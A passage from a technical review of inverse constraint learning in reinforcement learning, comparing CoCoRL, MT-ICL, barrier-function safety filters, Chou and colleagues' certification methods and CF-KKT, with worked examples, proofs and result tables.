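A policy outside the hull may be safe or unsafe. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues ask when the learner can be sure that it is unsafe. With experts who might be indifferent to everything the answer is never, so they add an assumption that rules out such experts. The policies that are then certain to be unsafe form a cone at each corner of the hull, pointing away from the other demonstrations (Theorems 8 and 9). The cone belonging to expert i contains the policies with

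f(π) = f(π_i) + Σ β_j (f(π_i) − f(π_j)), summed over the other experts j, with every β_j greater than 0

Suppose the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features and π is in the cone. For expert i, the return of π equals the return of the expert's own policy plus a sum over the other demonstrations j, where each term is β_j times the expert's advantage over demonstration j. None of these advantages can be negative, because the other demonstrations were safe and the expert could have copied any of them. If at least one advantage is positive, π would give the expert a higher return than the policy it chose. The expert didn't choose π, so π must be unsafe.

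The safety of any policy outside both the hull and the cones is uncertain. One set of constraints and rewards explains the demonstrations and allows the policy, while another explains them equally well and forbids it.

The hull requires features that include everything safety depends on. The cones also require the features to include everything the experts care about, which is a much stronger assumption. Consider two drivers who speed for an average of 2 and 5 seconds per trip, with speeding as the only feature. The driver who speeds for 5 seconds could have copied the other one and didn't, so they must like speeding, and more than 5 seconds must be forbidden. By the same reasoning, the driver who speeds for 2 seconds must dislike it, so less than 2 seconds must be forbidden too. This second conclusion is absurd, and it follows only because the features leave out the drivers' real motive,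 arriving on time. The four features used for the driving constraints leave out even which way each driver wants to turn, so cones built from them would not be trustworthy.

In the three-action example, the features do include everything, but the cones are still useless because they contain no policy an agent could carry out. For the first expert, the formula gives p_c = −0.5β_2, which is a negative probability. It also gives a negative p_b for the second expert and a negative p_a for the third.

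The policy "always a" comes close to being ruled out. The first expert's policy is halfway between "always b" and "always a", which puts "always a" on the surface of the first expert's cone, with β_2 = 0 and β_3 = 1, instead of inside it. The learner can't rule it out because the first expert may have had reward (1, 1, 0) and been indifferent between a and b. Such an expert still prefers its own policy to the second expert's, so the assumption holds, but "always a" would earn it no more than it already gets, so its not choosing "always a" is no evidence of a rule. If the learner knew that the first expert strictly preferred its own policy to "always b", it could rule out "always a" and every other mixture of a and b that uses a more than half the time.

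The triangle of all possible policies therefore divides as follows, measured by area:

| Part of the triangle | Share | Actually safe? | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hull | 1/4 | Yes | Safe |
| a at most half the time, and c more often than a | 1/2 | Yes | Nothing |
| a more than half the time | 1/4 | No | Nothing |

### Can the learner do anything new?

Kim and colleagues call CoCoRL elegant but object that it forces the learner "to simply replay previous expert behavior". They conclude that the learner cannot meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task. Liu and colleagues repeat the objection in their survey. They call the hull a worst-case, or pessimistic, constraint and note that it excludes any policy that takes an action in a state where no expert took it.

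Whether they are right depends on the features. If the features are the full occupancy measure, as in Lindner and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the objection is correct. A policy in the hull then divides its time among states and actions exactly as some mixture of the experts would. Mixing doesn't help the learner, because some corner of the hull always has the highest return, and every corner is a demonstrated policy. Computing the facets and solving the constrained optimisation problem therefore gives no better result than choosing the demonstrated policy with the highest return on the new task. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this for any reward that is linear in the features.

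With full occupancy measures, the hull is stricter than Liu and colleagues' description suggests, because it also excludes new combinations of familiar behaviour. Suppose a road has two stretches, and one expert driver speeds only on the first while another speeds only on the second. A policy that copies the first driver and then the second does nothing that the experts haven't done, but it speeds on both stretches, and no mixture of the two drivers does that as often. This caution is justified, since the safety constraint may allow a driver to speed on only one stretch.

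The objection fails when the features are coarser. The learner may then use any policy whose *totals* fall in the hull, however much its behaviour differs from the experts'. In the three-action example, suppose that the only feature is whether the agent chose a. The experts' totals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the hull is the interval from 0 to 0.5, which matches the true rule exactly. "Always c" has a total of 0, the same as "always b", so the learner may use it. On the task that rewards only c, the learner now earns 1 instead of 0.5 from the same three demonstrations, using a policy that no expert showed.

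Lindner and colleagues' four driving features are coarse in this way. A policy that goes straight across the junction can have totals inside the drivers' hull, even though all the recorded drivers turned. Choosing the best demonstrator is no longer enough, because the new reward depends on where the car goes, which the four safety features do not measure.

The extra freedom relies on the assumption that safety depends only on the features, which can't be checked from demonstrations. The three demonstrations don't rule out a second rule that limits c to half the time. If that rule existed, the learner with one feature would still choose "always c" and break it.

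Kim and colleagues attribute their method's ability to generalise to "the side information of a reasonable set of constraints", meaning the constraint class C. CoCoRL's short list of features is also side information, because it limits the possible costs to weighted sums of those features. Both methods therefore generalise only as far as someone's prior judgement about the form of the constraint allows. When the demonstrations leave several constraints possible, CoCoRL enforces all of them, whereas Kim and colleagues use the experts' rewards to choose one.

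## What does knowing the rewards add?

CoCoRL uses demonstrations only as evidence that policies are safe. A learner that also knows the experts' rewards can use demonstrations to infer that other policies are unsafe. If an expert chose the best safe policy for a known reward, any policy that would have earned more must break a constraint.

In the three-action example, the expert with reward (1, 0.5, 0) earned 0.75. Every policy with p_a + 0.5p_b > 0.75 is therefore unsafe, including "always a", which neither the hull nor its cones could rule out. The expert with reward (1, 0, 0.5) also earned 0.75, so every policy with p_a + 0.5p_c > 0.75 is unsafe. The third expert earned as much as any policy could, so its choice doesn't rule out any policy.

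These two inequalities cover two thirds of the unsafe policies, measured by area. They miss the policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), for example, which breaks the rule but would have earned either expert a reward of only 0.7.

The learner can close this gap by assuming that there is just one constraint, linear in the occupancy measure. The first two experts would both have earned more without it, so they must both be exactly at its limit. The only straight line in the triangle that passes through both of their policies is p_a = 0.5. This recovers the hidden rule and shows that "always c" is safe, although nobody demonstrated it. In larger problems this argument needs many more experts, as Kim and colleagues show. It also depends heavily on there being no second rule, such as the possible limit on c from the first section.

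### When the inference goes wrong

The inference requires that the expert chose the best safe policy. Suppose the first expert is careless and plays (0.4, 0.6, 0), which earns 0.7. Because (0.5, 0.5, 0) earns 0.75, the learner would wrongly conclude that it is unsafe. If the learner knows that the expert earns at most 0.05 less than the best safe policy, it can still rule out policies that earn more than 0.75.

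The stated reward also has to be complete. If a delivery driver dislikes motorways but the learner's reward function counts only travel time, the dislike looks like a ban on motorways. Recordings of other drivers help only if some of those drivers don't share the dislike.

### Applying the inference to part of a run

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the inference for short sequences of actions (Lemma 1). If replacing an optimal expert's next few actions, from any state it visited, leads to a higher total reward, the new sequence must break the constraint at some step. The total includes the most that the agent could still earn safely afterwards, so it accounts for sequences that earn a quick reward but leave the agent in a worse state. If such a sequence were safe, the expert could have switched to it and done better overall.

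The lemma does not identify which step breaks the constraint. Zhang and colleagues' method, which builds on the lemma, randomly changes the expert's actions, simulates the results in a learned model of the dynamics, and keeps the sequences that seem to earn more reward. It then trains a neural network to give each of these sequences a high average cost, which can also raise the cost of harmless steps. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the resulting constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than policies from ICSDICE, an earlier method that had access to additional and possibly unsafe recordings.

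Demonstrations of several tasks can narrow down which step is at fault. If a forbidden shortcut has ten steps and experts on other tasks use nine of them, the problem is probably the tenth.

### The single-task game

In a large problem, the learner cannot list every policy that would have earned more than the expert. Kim and colleagues find such policies by reinforcement learning instead. Write J_c(π) for the expected total cost of policy π under a candidate cost function c, and G_r(π) for its return, both over runs of T steps without discounting. For one task with expert π_E, the learner's problem is to

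maximise G_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) for every c in C

Any of the candidates could be the true cost c\*, so the learner has to be at least as safe as the expert under all of them.

How much freedom this leaves the learner depends on the constraint class C. If C contains every possible cost function, only a policy with the expert's occupancy measure meets all the conditions, so the learner can only copy the expert on the demonstrated task. Kim and colleagues criticise CoCoRL for this. If C contains only functions of the car's speed, the learner can choose a different route as long as it drives at similar speeds.

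Adding a multiplier λ for the conditions and rearranging gives

max over c in C and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of G_{r−λc}(π_E) − G_{r−λc}(π)

This difference is the expert's score minus the learner's under the penalised reward r − λc. Kim and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a policy player tries to reduce the difference and a constraint player tries to increase it. Inverse reinforcement learning can take the same form, except that the second player chooses the whole reward, not just the penalty.

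Their algorithm starts with some cost function c_1 and repeats two steps:

1. Use constrained reinforcement learning to find the policy π_i with the highest return whose cost under c_i is no more than the expert's.
2. Choose the next cost function c_{i+1} to maximise the sum of J_c(π_j) − J_c(π_E) over all the policies found so far, minus a regularisation term that discourages abrupt changes.

The first policy usually earns more than the expert by doing something forbidden. The second step penalises that behaviour, so the next policy has to earn more in some other way, and the two steps repeat. The sum has to include the earlier policies because the search could otherwise repeat itself. If two shortcuts are forbidden, a learner that used only the latest policy might penalise the first, then stop penalising it when it starts to penalise the second.

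### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The second step is a *no-regret* update. Regret here is the payoff the constraint player lost by not using the best single cost function in every round, and is unrelated to reward on a new task. Let ε̄ be this regret averaged over the N rounds and divided by T. A no-regret method makes ε̄ shrink to zero as N grows.

Theorem 3.1 says that for at least one of the cost functions c_1, …, c_N, the policy π from the first step satisfies

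J_{c\*}(π) ≤ J_{c\*}(π_E) + ε̄T and G_r(π) ≥ G_r(π_E)

So the policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe under the true cost, which the learner never observes.

The second inequality holds because the expert always meets its own cost limit. Constrained reinforcement learning can therefore choose the expert's policy, so the best policy it can choose gets at least as much reward as the expert's.

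For the first inequality, note that every policy π_i costs no more than the expert under c_i, so the constraint player's payoff is never above zero. By the definition of ε̄, no fixed cost function could have had an average payoff above ε̄T. The true cost is one of the candidates, so this limit applies to it as well:

average over i of [J_{c\*}(π_i) − J_{c\*}(π_E)] ≤ ε̄T

At least one policy must do no worse than the average, which completes the proof. The published appendix swaps the two costs in this last inequality, but the line before it has them in the correct order.

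The theorem requires the expert to be safe but not optimal, a point Kim and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer. A suboptimal expert can mislead the learner about the constraint, but the learned policy will still earn at least as much reward as the expert's and be nearly as safe.

On the demonstrated task, however, the guarantee is weak, because copying the expert exactly would satisfy both inequalities with ε̄ = 0. The reason to learn a cost function is to use it on other tasks. Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover those, and a later theorem covers them only on average. The permitted excess also grows with the length of the run. With ε̄ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the policy's cost may exceed the expert's by up to 10. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the N cost functions is good, so the algorithm selects one using validation data.

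### Why one task forbids too much

Older single-task methods tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do because they choose constraints by maximum likelihood. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the underlying model, in which each permitted run has a probability proportional to exp(reward) and each forbidden run has a probability of zero. Forbidding a run that nobody took leaves more probability for the others, so it always makes the demonstrations more likely.

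Suppose there are two equally good routes and three recordings all use the first. The probability of this is 1/8 without a constraint and 1 if the second route is forbidden. To avoid forbidding routes just because no recording uses them, such methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data well.

The game has a similar problem. Qadri and colleagues analyse a version in which the constraint step trains a perfect classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The cost of a state s is then

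c(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the expert visit s. Because the learner keeps some randomness, the cost is infinite wherever the expert never goes.

The three-action example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Let C contain all cost functions with values between −1 and 1, with a limit of zero on the total cost. The hidden rule then assigns a cost of 1 to a and −1 to b and c, because p_a − p_b − p_c ≤ 0 is the same as p_a ≤ 0.5. Suppose the learner sees only the expert with reward (1, 0.5, 0). Without a constraint, its first policy almost always chooses a and occasionally chooses the other actions. The constraint step then assigns a cost of 1 to a and −1 to b. It also assigns 1 to c, because the learner sometimes chose c and the expert never did. The learned rule is p_a − p_b + p_c ≤ 0, which requires choosing b at least half the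 time. On a new task that rewards only c, this would halve the learner's return, as CoCoRL's hull did.

### One constraint with a multiplier for each task

MT-ICL plays the game for K tasks at once. Each task k has its own reward r_k, expert π_E,k, policy π_k and multiplier λ_k, but all of them share the cost function c:

max over c in C, min over π_1, …, π_K, max over λ_1, …, λ_K ≥ 0, of Σ_k [ G_{r_k−λ_k c}(π_E,k) − G_{r_k−λ_k c}(π_k) ]

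With a single task, the multiplier is often unnecessary. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth proved in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that if C contains every positive multiple of each of its members, the learner can search for the product λc directly. The problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known reward and an unknown penalty. In five simulated robot environments, their simpler method matched or beat an established method that adjusts a multiplier separately.

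That shortcut doesn't work for several tasks, because they can need different multipliers and no single product λc can match them all. Hugessen and colleagues likewise note that a cost function learned with their method needs a new multiplier when the learner uses it on a new task.

The multi-task algorithm (Algorithm 3) differs from the single-task one in three ways:

- Before the first round, it discards every candidate under which any demonstrated policy has a total cost above zero.
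- In each round, it trains K policies, one for each task, all with the current cost function and a limit of zero.
- It then chooses the next cost function by comparing all K learners with all K experts, averaged over the tasks and added up over the rounds so far.

The limit has to be the same for every task because a new task has no expert whose cost could be used to set it. When runs have a fixed length T, the limit can be set to zero without loss of generality, because subtracting ξ/T from the cost of every step turns a limit of ξ on the total cost into a limit of zero. The class C must then include these shifted costs.

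Every candidate left after MT-ICL's discarding step permits all the demonstrated policies and therefore, as in CoCoRL's safety proof, every weighted average of them. So whichever candidate MT-ICL chooses, the safe set it infers contains the hull that CoCoRL builds when it uses full occupancy measures. With exact data, MT-ICL never has more regret on a new task than this version of CoCoRL, but it can be unsafe where CoCoRL would be safe.

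The discarding step doesn't use the rewards. By itself, it would leave the learner with many candidate constraints, possibly including one that permits everything. The rewards let the learner choose among them by finding high-reward policies that the experts rejected.

### Why pooling is different from averaging

A simpler way to use K tasks is to learn K constraints separately, then either average them or take the highest of the K costs for each action. The table compares these options in the three-action example after one round. As before, the learners keep a little randomness and there is no regularisation term.

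| Data used | Cost of (a, b, c) | Policies within the limit of zero |
|---|---|---|
| First task only | (1, −1, 1) | b at least half the time |
| Second task only | (1, 1, −1) | c at least half the time |
| Third task only | (1, −1, 1) | b at least half the time |
| Average of the three | (1, −1/3, 1/3) | p_b ≥ 3p_a + p_c |
| Highest of the three | (1, 1, 1) | None |
| All tasks together | (1, −1, −1) | a at most half the time |

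The average forbids what the first two experts actually did, and the highest cost forbids everything. Only the pooled data produce the true rule.

The two methods differ in how they treat an action that only some experts use. The first and third experts never choose c, so the separate constraint learned from each gives c a high cost, and in the average these two constraints outweigh the second expert's evidence that c is allowed. When the learner fits one cost function to all the data, one expert's use of c can be enough to show that it is allowed. If c had a cost of 1, the second expert could stay within the limit only if a had a cost of −1, but a is the action that the unconstrained policies overuse most.

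Qadri and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. With pooled data, ρ_E(s) is the sum of all the experts' visits, so the cost is infinite only where no expert goes. An average of separately learned costs is infinite wherever at least one expert doesn't go. Adding tasks therefore makes the pooled constraint less strict and the averaged one stricter. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of combination on a simulated maze with ten goals. The averaged and highest-cost constraints included many walls that weren't in the maze, while the pooled constraint closely matched the real walls.

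Pooling multiplies the computation, because every round requires a new policy for each task. Qadri and colleagues therefore stopped at about 200 combinations of start and goal, and they attribute some of the remaining errors in their learned constraints to the gaps in coverage.

### What changes in practice

The algorithm in the theorem maximises the difference in total cost, but Kim and colleagues' working implementation trains a neural network by regression, with a target of 1 for the learner's data and −1 for the experts'. If a state makes up equal shares of both sets, the best prediction is 0. If it is nine times as common among the experts, the best prediction is −0.8. The network therefore estimates how typical a state is of the learner or the experts, which is related to a cost but is not the quantity in the proof.

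Kim and colleagues use a PID controller to keep the multipliers from oscillating. It responds to the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess. They also start each round by training the policy to imitate the expert, which saves time in the simulator.

In the single-task experiments, a poor early cost function can give the expert such a low cost that the learner cannot realistically match it. The implementation therefore starts with a looser limit and gradually tightens it to the expert's cost.

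Theorem 3.1 does not cover these changes, and Hugessen and colleagues say its assumptions often fail for deep neural networks anyway. The theorem mainly explains why the approach is reasonable, so evidence that the practical method works has to come from its experiments.

### Using the learned constraint to train a safety filter

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a variant of MT-ICL to build a *safety filter*, a program that monitors an existing controller and changes its commands only when they would lead to danger.

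Their filter is based on a *control barrier function*, a function B(x) of the system's state x that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. In every state where the filter operates, there must be some command that satisfies

dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This limits how quickly the system can approach the boundary. If B is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α(B) = B per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, but at half a metre it must slow to half a metre per second. At the boundary B can't decrease at all, so the system stays inside. At each moment, the filter picks the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies the inequality.

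Training such a function requires examples of safe and unsafe states, and the unsafe ones must include every state from which failure is inevitable, not just collisions. According to Qadri and colleagues, an ideal constraint learner recovers this set. Including all of these states makes constraints hard to transfer between vehicles, but it is useful here.

Yang and Sibai replace the known reward with a known *reference controller*, which pursues the goal and ignores safety. For a small robot, it might head straight for the target. They assume the expert follows this controller except where doing so would be unsafe. The learner simulates the controller with a filter based on its current constraint, then retrains the constraint to distinguish the simulated states from the expert's. After several rounds, it uses the constraint to label a new set of simulated states and trains the barrier function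 on those labels. If the expert departs from the reference controller for any other reason, the constraint will be too strict, as with an incomplete reward.

They tested the method on four simulated systems and compared it with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe and does not use the reference controller to label states. They also trained a barrier function with the true safety labels to show what perfect labelling would achieve. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and the percentage that reached the goal.

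| System | ROCBF: collisions / successes | Learned constraint: collisions / successes | True labels: collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding a round obstacle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car with fixed speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

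The large gaps between the first two methods suggest that knowing what the expert was trying to do is very useful. But they don't isolate the value of that knowledge, because Yang and Sibai's method also uses the system's dynamics to simulate additional training data.

The results are weakest for the quadrotor, which has more than ten times as many collisions as under the true labels. Part of the increase comes from a shortcut in training. To save time, Yang and Sibai leave the barrier function until the last round and use a coarse search over possible commands before then. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate falls to 9.3%, but training takes about a quarter longer.

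The learned constraint also tends to forbid places the experts did not visit. In the first scenario, the experts stayed fairly close to the obstacle, and the constraint marks the open space farther away as unsafe.

Results depend strongly on the cutoff above which a state counts as unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system. They suggest choosing it by testing several values on validation data. That would be difficult in a real application, because further safe demonstrations can show that a cutoff is too strict but not that it is too lenient.

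Yang and Sibai describe the extension to several tasks, each with its own reference controller, only in a remark. But their first scenario is close to a multi-task experiment, because each of its 150 recordings has its own start and goal. The later *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a barrier function during imitation from recordings of states, without the expert's actions or safety labels.

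## What can be certified when the form of the constraint is known?

MT-ICL returns one constraint out of the many that may fit the demonstrations, without showing which parts of it the data support. A more cautious learner could keep every constraint that fits and rely only on conclusions that hold under all of them. If the true constraint is among them, anything they all allow is safe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay developed this idea for robots between 2018 and 2020, before CoCoRL and MT-ICL.

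Their constraints are hard and apply to individual states, so the robot must never enter a forbidden region, whatever its task. Their tasks differ mainly in where the robot starts and where it has to go. In most of their experiments, shorter paths have higher reward.

### Finding trajectories that must be unsafe

In their 2018 paper, Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling to find trajectories that have the same start and goal as a demonstration but a higher reward, and so must break the hidden constraint. The sampler treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from a trajectory that beats the demonstration, it picks a random direction and computes how far it can move before the trajectory stops being better or breaks a known limit, such as the robot's top speed. It then jumps to a random point along that stretch and repeats the process. After many jumps,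 the samples spread evenly over all the better trajectories within the known limits.

A sampled trajectory shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. To narrow this down, the learner also resamples short pieces of a demonstration and keeps the rest unchanged. If only one state differs from the demonstration, that state must be the forbidden one. This works when the total reward is a sum over steps, because improving one piece then improves the whole trajectory.

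The learner next divides the space into cells and gives each cell i a variable O_i, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. An integer program looks for values that satisfy

Σ O_i = 0 over the cells that each demonstration visits

Σ O_i ≥ 1 over the cells that each better trajectory visits

All tasks share the same variables, so a demonstration of one task can show that cells on a better trajectory for another are safe. To test whether a cell must be forbidden, the learner adds the condition that the cell is safe and solves the program again. If there is no solution, the cell must be forbidden.

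Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2^25 (about 34 million) possible forbidden regions.

| Demonstrations | Regions that fit the demonstrations | Regions that also fit the better trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three regions differ only in two cells, at least one of which is forbidden. No further task could determine which of them are forbidden, because no start and goal have a better trajectory that crosses only one of the two.

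### How far into a forbidden region the evidence reaches

Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot can move at most a distance Δx in one step, the learner can certify a state as forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge (Theorem 1). A trajectory better than the demonstration must contain a forbidden state, but the learner can tell which state it is only if it knows all the others are safe. The trajectory must therefore enter the forbidden state directly from a safe one. Even some states near the edge may be impossible to certify. Along a long straight wall, for example, no path shorter than the demonstration has just one state inside the wall.

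The limit on safe states matters more for a new task. On a grid, the learner can certify a cell as safe only if a demonstrator visited it. The robot may still combine visited cells in new ways, under the assumption that the constraint applies to each state separately and not to totals over a run. CoCoRL does not always allow such combinations when its features are the full occupancy measure.

### Certifying what every consistent constraint agrees on

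The 2019 paper by Chou and colleagues draws conclusions beyond the visited cells by using a formula for the forbidden region. The formula's unknown numbers, such as the edges of a box, are the parameters θ. The learner certifies a state as safe if it is safe under every θ that fits the data, and as unsafe if it is unsafe under every such θ. All other states remain undecided.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the form adds. Suppose a machine shakes dangerously at certain speeds between 0 and 100 turns per second. The learner knows that the dangerous speeds form a single interval from l to u, but it doesn't know l or u. It sees two jobs:

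- In the first job, the operator runs the machine at 70, although 60 would have earned more. So 70 is safe and 60 is unsafe.
- The second job has two stages, which the operator runs at 10 and 20. Running them at 25 and 35 would have earned more, so at least one of those speeds is unsafe.

The second job doesn't show which of 25 and 35 is unsafe. But any interval that contains both 25 and 60 also contains 35, so 35 is unsafe either way. The consistent intervals are therefore those with l above 20 and at most 35, and u at least 60 and below 70. The table shows what the learner can certify under this assumption and under weaker ones.

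| Assumed form of the unsafe speeds | Certainly safe | Certainly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| One interval | 0 to 20 and 70 to 100 | 35 to 60 |
| At most two intervals | 10, 20 and 70 | 60 |
| Any set of speeds | 10, 20 and 70 | 60 |

If there is only one interval, the learner can certify speeds that no operator used, such as 90. If a second interval is possible, it could be arbitrarily narrow and lie anywhere between the demonstrated speeds, so the learner can certify almost none of those speeds.

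In higher dimensions, the learner checks a state by solving the problem twice, once requiring the state to be safe and once requiring it to be unsafe. If the problem has no solution when the state is required to be safe, the state must be unsafe, and vice versa. A similar program finds the largest cube around a state on which all constraints consistent with the demonstrations agree, and a planner can use such cubes to find new routes. CoCoRL applies the same principle to policies, but relies on the true safe set being convex rather than having a particular shape.

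In simulation, seven demonstrations were enough for Chou and colleagues to recover a six-dimensional box almost exactly. The box limited the position and tilt of a robot arm's hand. They also trained a neural network on the same safe and unsafe trajectories, but it was less accurate in this test, and its accuracy sometimes fell as they added demonstrations. They attribute this to the network learning a single constraint that roughly fits the data.

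### When the assumed form is wrong

In the safety proof, the true parameters always fit the data, so whatever holds for every set of parameters that fits the data must be true. The proof fails if the assumed family doesn't contain the true constraint.

In the machine example, suppose a second interval, from 80 to 85, is also dangerous. Neither job provides evidence of it, so a learner that assumes there is only one dangerous interval would certify 80 as safe.

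Chou and colleagues suggest starting with one box and adding more only when the current number can't explain the data. This wouldn't help here, because one interval explains both jobs. They prove that with too few boxes, the learner may certify unsafe states as safe and safe states as unsafe (Theorem 3). With too many, whatever it certifies is correct, but it may certify very little (Theorem 2). An upper limit on the number of boxes has to come from outside knowledge, since demonstrations can never rule out a forbidden region that no task has come near.

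### Solving for the reward and the constraint together

Sampling works only if the learner knows the reward exactly, because it has to recognise which trajectories are better. In 2020, Chou and colleagues replaced the sampled trajectories with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe what must be true at the best point of a constrained problem. If no small change would improve a demonstration, any remaining pull of the reward must be held back by a constraint that the demonstration is touching. For a demonstration x, a reward r and a hidden constraint g(x, θ) ≤ 0, the conditions are

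g(x, θ) ≤ 0

λ ≥ 0

λ g(x, θ) = 0

∇r(x) = λ ∇g(x, θ)

The first condition requires the demonstration to be safe. λ is the constraint's multiplier, and the third condition allows it to be positive only if the demonstration is exactly at the limit. In the last condition, ∇ is the slopes with respect to each part of the trajectory. The full version also has terms for the dynamics and other known constraints. As in MT-ICL, the demonstrations share the constraint, but each has its own multipliers.

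Suppose a van driver obeys an unknown speed limit θ. Driving at speed v earns the driver wv − ev², where e is a known fuel cost and w is the unknown value of speed. The last condition becomes w − 2ev = λ.

On the first trip, e is 0.01 and the driver goes at 40, so w − 0.8 = λ. Either w is 0.8 and the driver doesn't want to go faster, or w is higher and the limit is exactly 40. On the second trip, a heavy load raises e to 0.02 and the driver goes at 30, so w − 1.2 = λ. The first trip showed that 40 is allowed, so 30 is below the limit, λ is 0 on the second trip, and w = 1.2. On the first trip λ is therefore 0.4, so the limit is 40, and without it the driver would have gone at 60.

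The two trips reveal both unknowns only when taken together, and only because w is the same on both. If the driver might have been in a hurry on just one of the trips, the second would provide no information about w on the first. Chou and colleagues likewise assume that all the demonstrations share one set of unknown reward weights. Their treatment of unknown rewards is therefore much narrower than CoCoRL's, which allows every expert to have a completely different reward.

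If the reward is a weighted sum of known terms, the learner can find the weights, multipliers and constraint parameters with one mixed-integer linear program. Binary variables encode the third condition, that either the multiplier is zero or the demonstration is at the limit. The learner then certifies a state as safe or unsafe only if it has that status under every combination of reward weights and constraint parameters consistent with the demonstrations.

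Uncertainty about the reward can only shrink the certified sets, but the number of unknown weights does not reliably predict by how much. In the longest-path example from the first section, two unknown weights prevented any certification, but Chou and colleagues recovered the region exactly with 20 unknown weights that all had to penalise long paths. In the van example, knowing that w is at least 1 would have been enough to identify the limit from the first trip.

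A demonstration can also satisfy the KKT conditions without being the best overall. For example, a path can pass an obstacle on the longer side, as long as no small adjustment would shorten it. But local optimality is weaker evidence about the constraint. In one example, a wall of zero thickness that just touches the paths would explain them, so the learner can't certify any area as forbidden, though it could if the paths were known to be the best overall.

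In a simulated test, a quadrotor had to avoid two buildings and keep its tilt, rotation speed and controls within limits. From six demonstrations, Chou and colleagues fitted all 23 constraint parameters in about 20 seconds, knowing only that each reward weight was between 0.01 and 3. Their 2019 method used the exact weights but did worse on the building constraints, because useful trajectories are hard to sample for a system with such complicated dynamics.

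To get these results, the learner needs equations for the dynamics and can't rely on a simulator alone, because the last KKT condition uses the derivatives of the dynamics. The assumed family must still contain the true constraint. The guarantee also requires demonstrations that satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, and human demonstrations rarely do. For imperfect demonstrations, the learner minimises the total violation of the conditions instead. This worked well for a robot bartender trained on five human demonstrations, but Chou and colleagues say it is difficult to guarantee that the resulting sets are safe.

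### Learning the dynamics from the demonstrations

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) removes the need for known dynamics by learning how points tracked in visual demonstrations move. It applies the KKT conditions to those points.

When the form of the constraint is known, Zhang and colleagues put their learned model of the dynamics into the KKT problem. They test this with one unknown number and one demonstration per robot. For a swimming robot, the method estimated the radius of an obstacle as 0.22 (the true value was 0.20), and for a quadcopter it found the exact value. Two other robots, one of them ant-like, had to stay to the right of a line at −3. The method put the line at −2.05 for the ant-like robot, which is too strict, and at −2.98 for the other. ICSDICE, the earlier method, put the ant-like robot's limit at −3.99, which would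 let it go too far left.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under smoothness conditions, a small error in the learned dynamics causes a roughly proportional error in the constraint parameter (Proposition 1). This is weaker than certification because the size of the error in the dynamics is unknown.

When the form of the constraint is unknown, counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT) trains a neural network on two kinds of evidence. The first is the KKT conditions, which the method applies to each of the experts' steps separately because applying them to whole trajectories made training unstable. It calculates the multiplier from the network's current output. The second kind of evidence is counterfactual: the altered action sequences that seem to earn more reward than the expert's.

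In each of the five robot tasks, at least 92% of the sequences selected as counterfactuals broke the constraint. But a network trained only on these counterfactuals rejected every step in the test data. A network trained with the KKT conditions alone accepted too many steps in four of the five tasks. The share of steps accepted by the full method differed from the correct share by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for the counterfactuals alone and 23 for the KKT conditions alone.

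In four simulated mazes, a planner using the learned constraint spent 4% to 9% of its steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner cut across corners in up to 6% of its steps.

### What happens when the reward is only approximate

An appendix tests CF-KKT with a learned reward. Zhang and colleagues fit a second neural network to the true reward values rather than inferring the reward from the experts' behaviour. In another version, they also fit the network to the true slopes of the reward, which are available only to someone who already knows the reward formula. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps.

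| Robot and what the constraint limits | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, exact reward | CF-KKT, fitted to values and slopes | CF-KKT, fitted to values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 37.3 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51.1 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100.2 | 138.0 |

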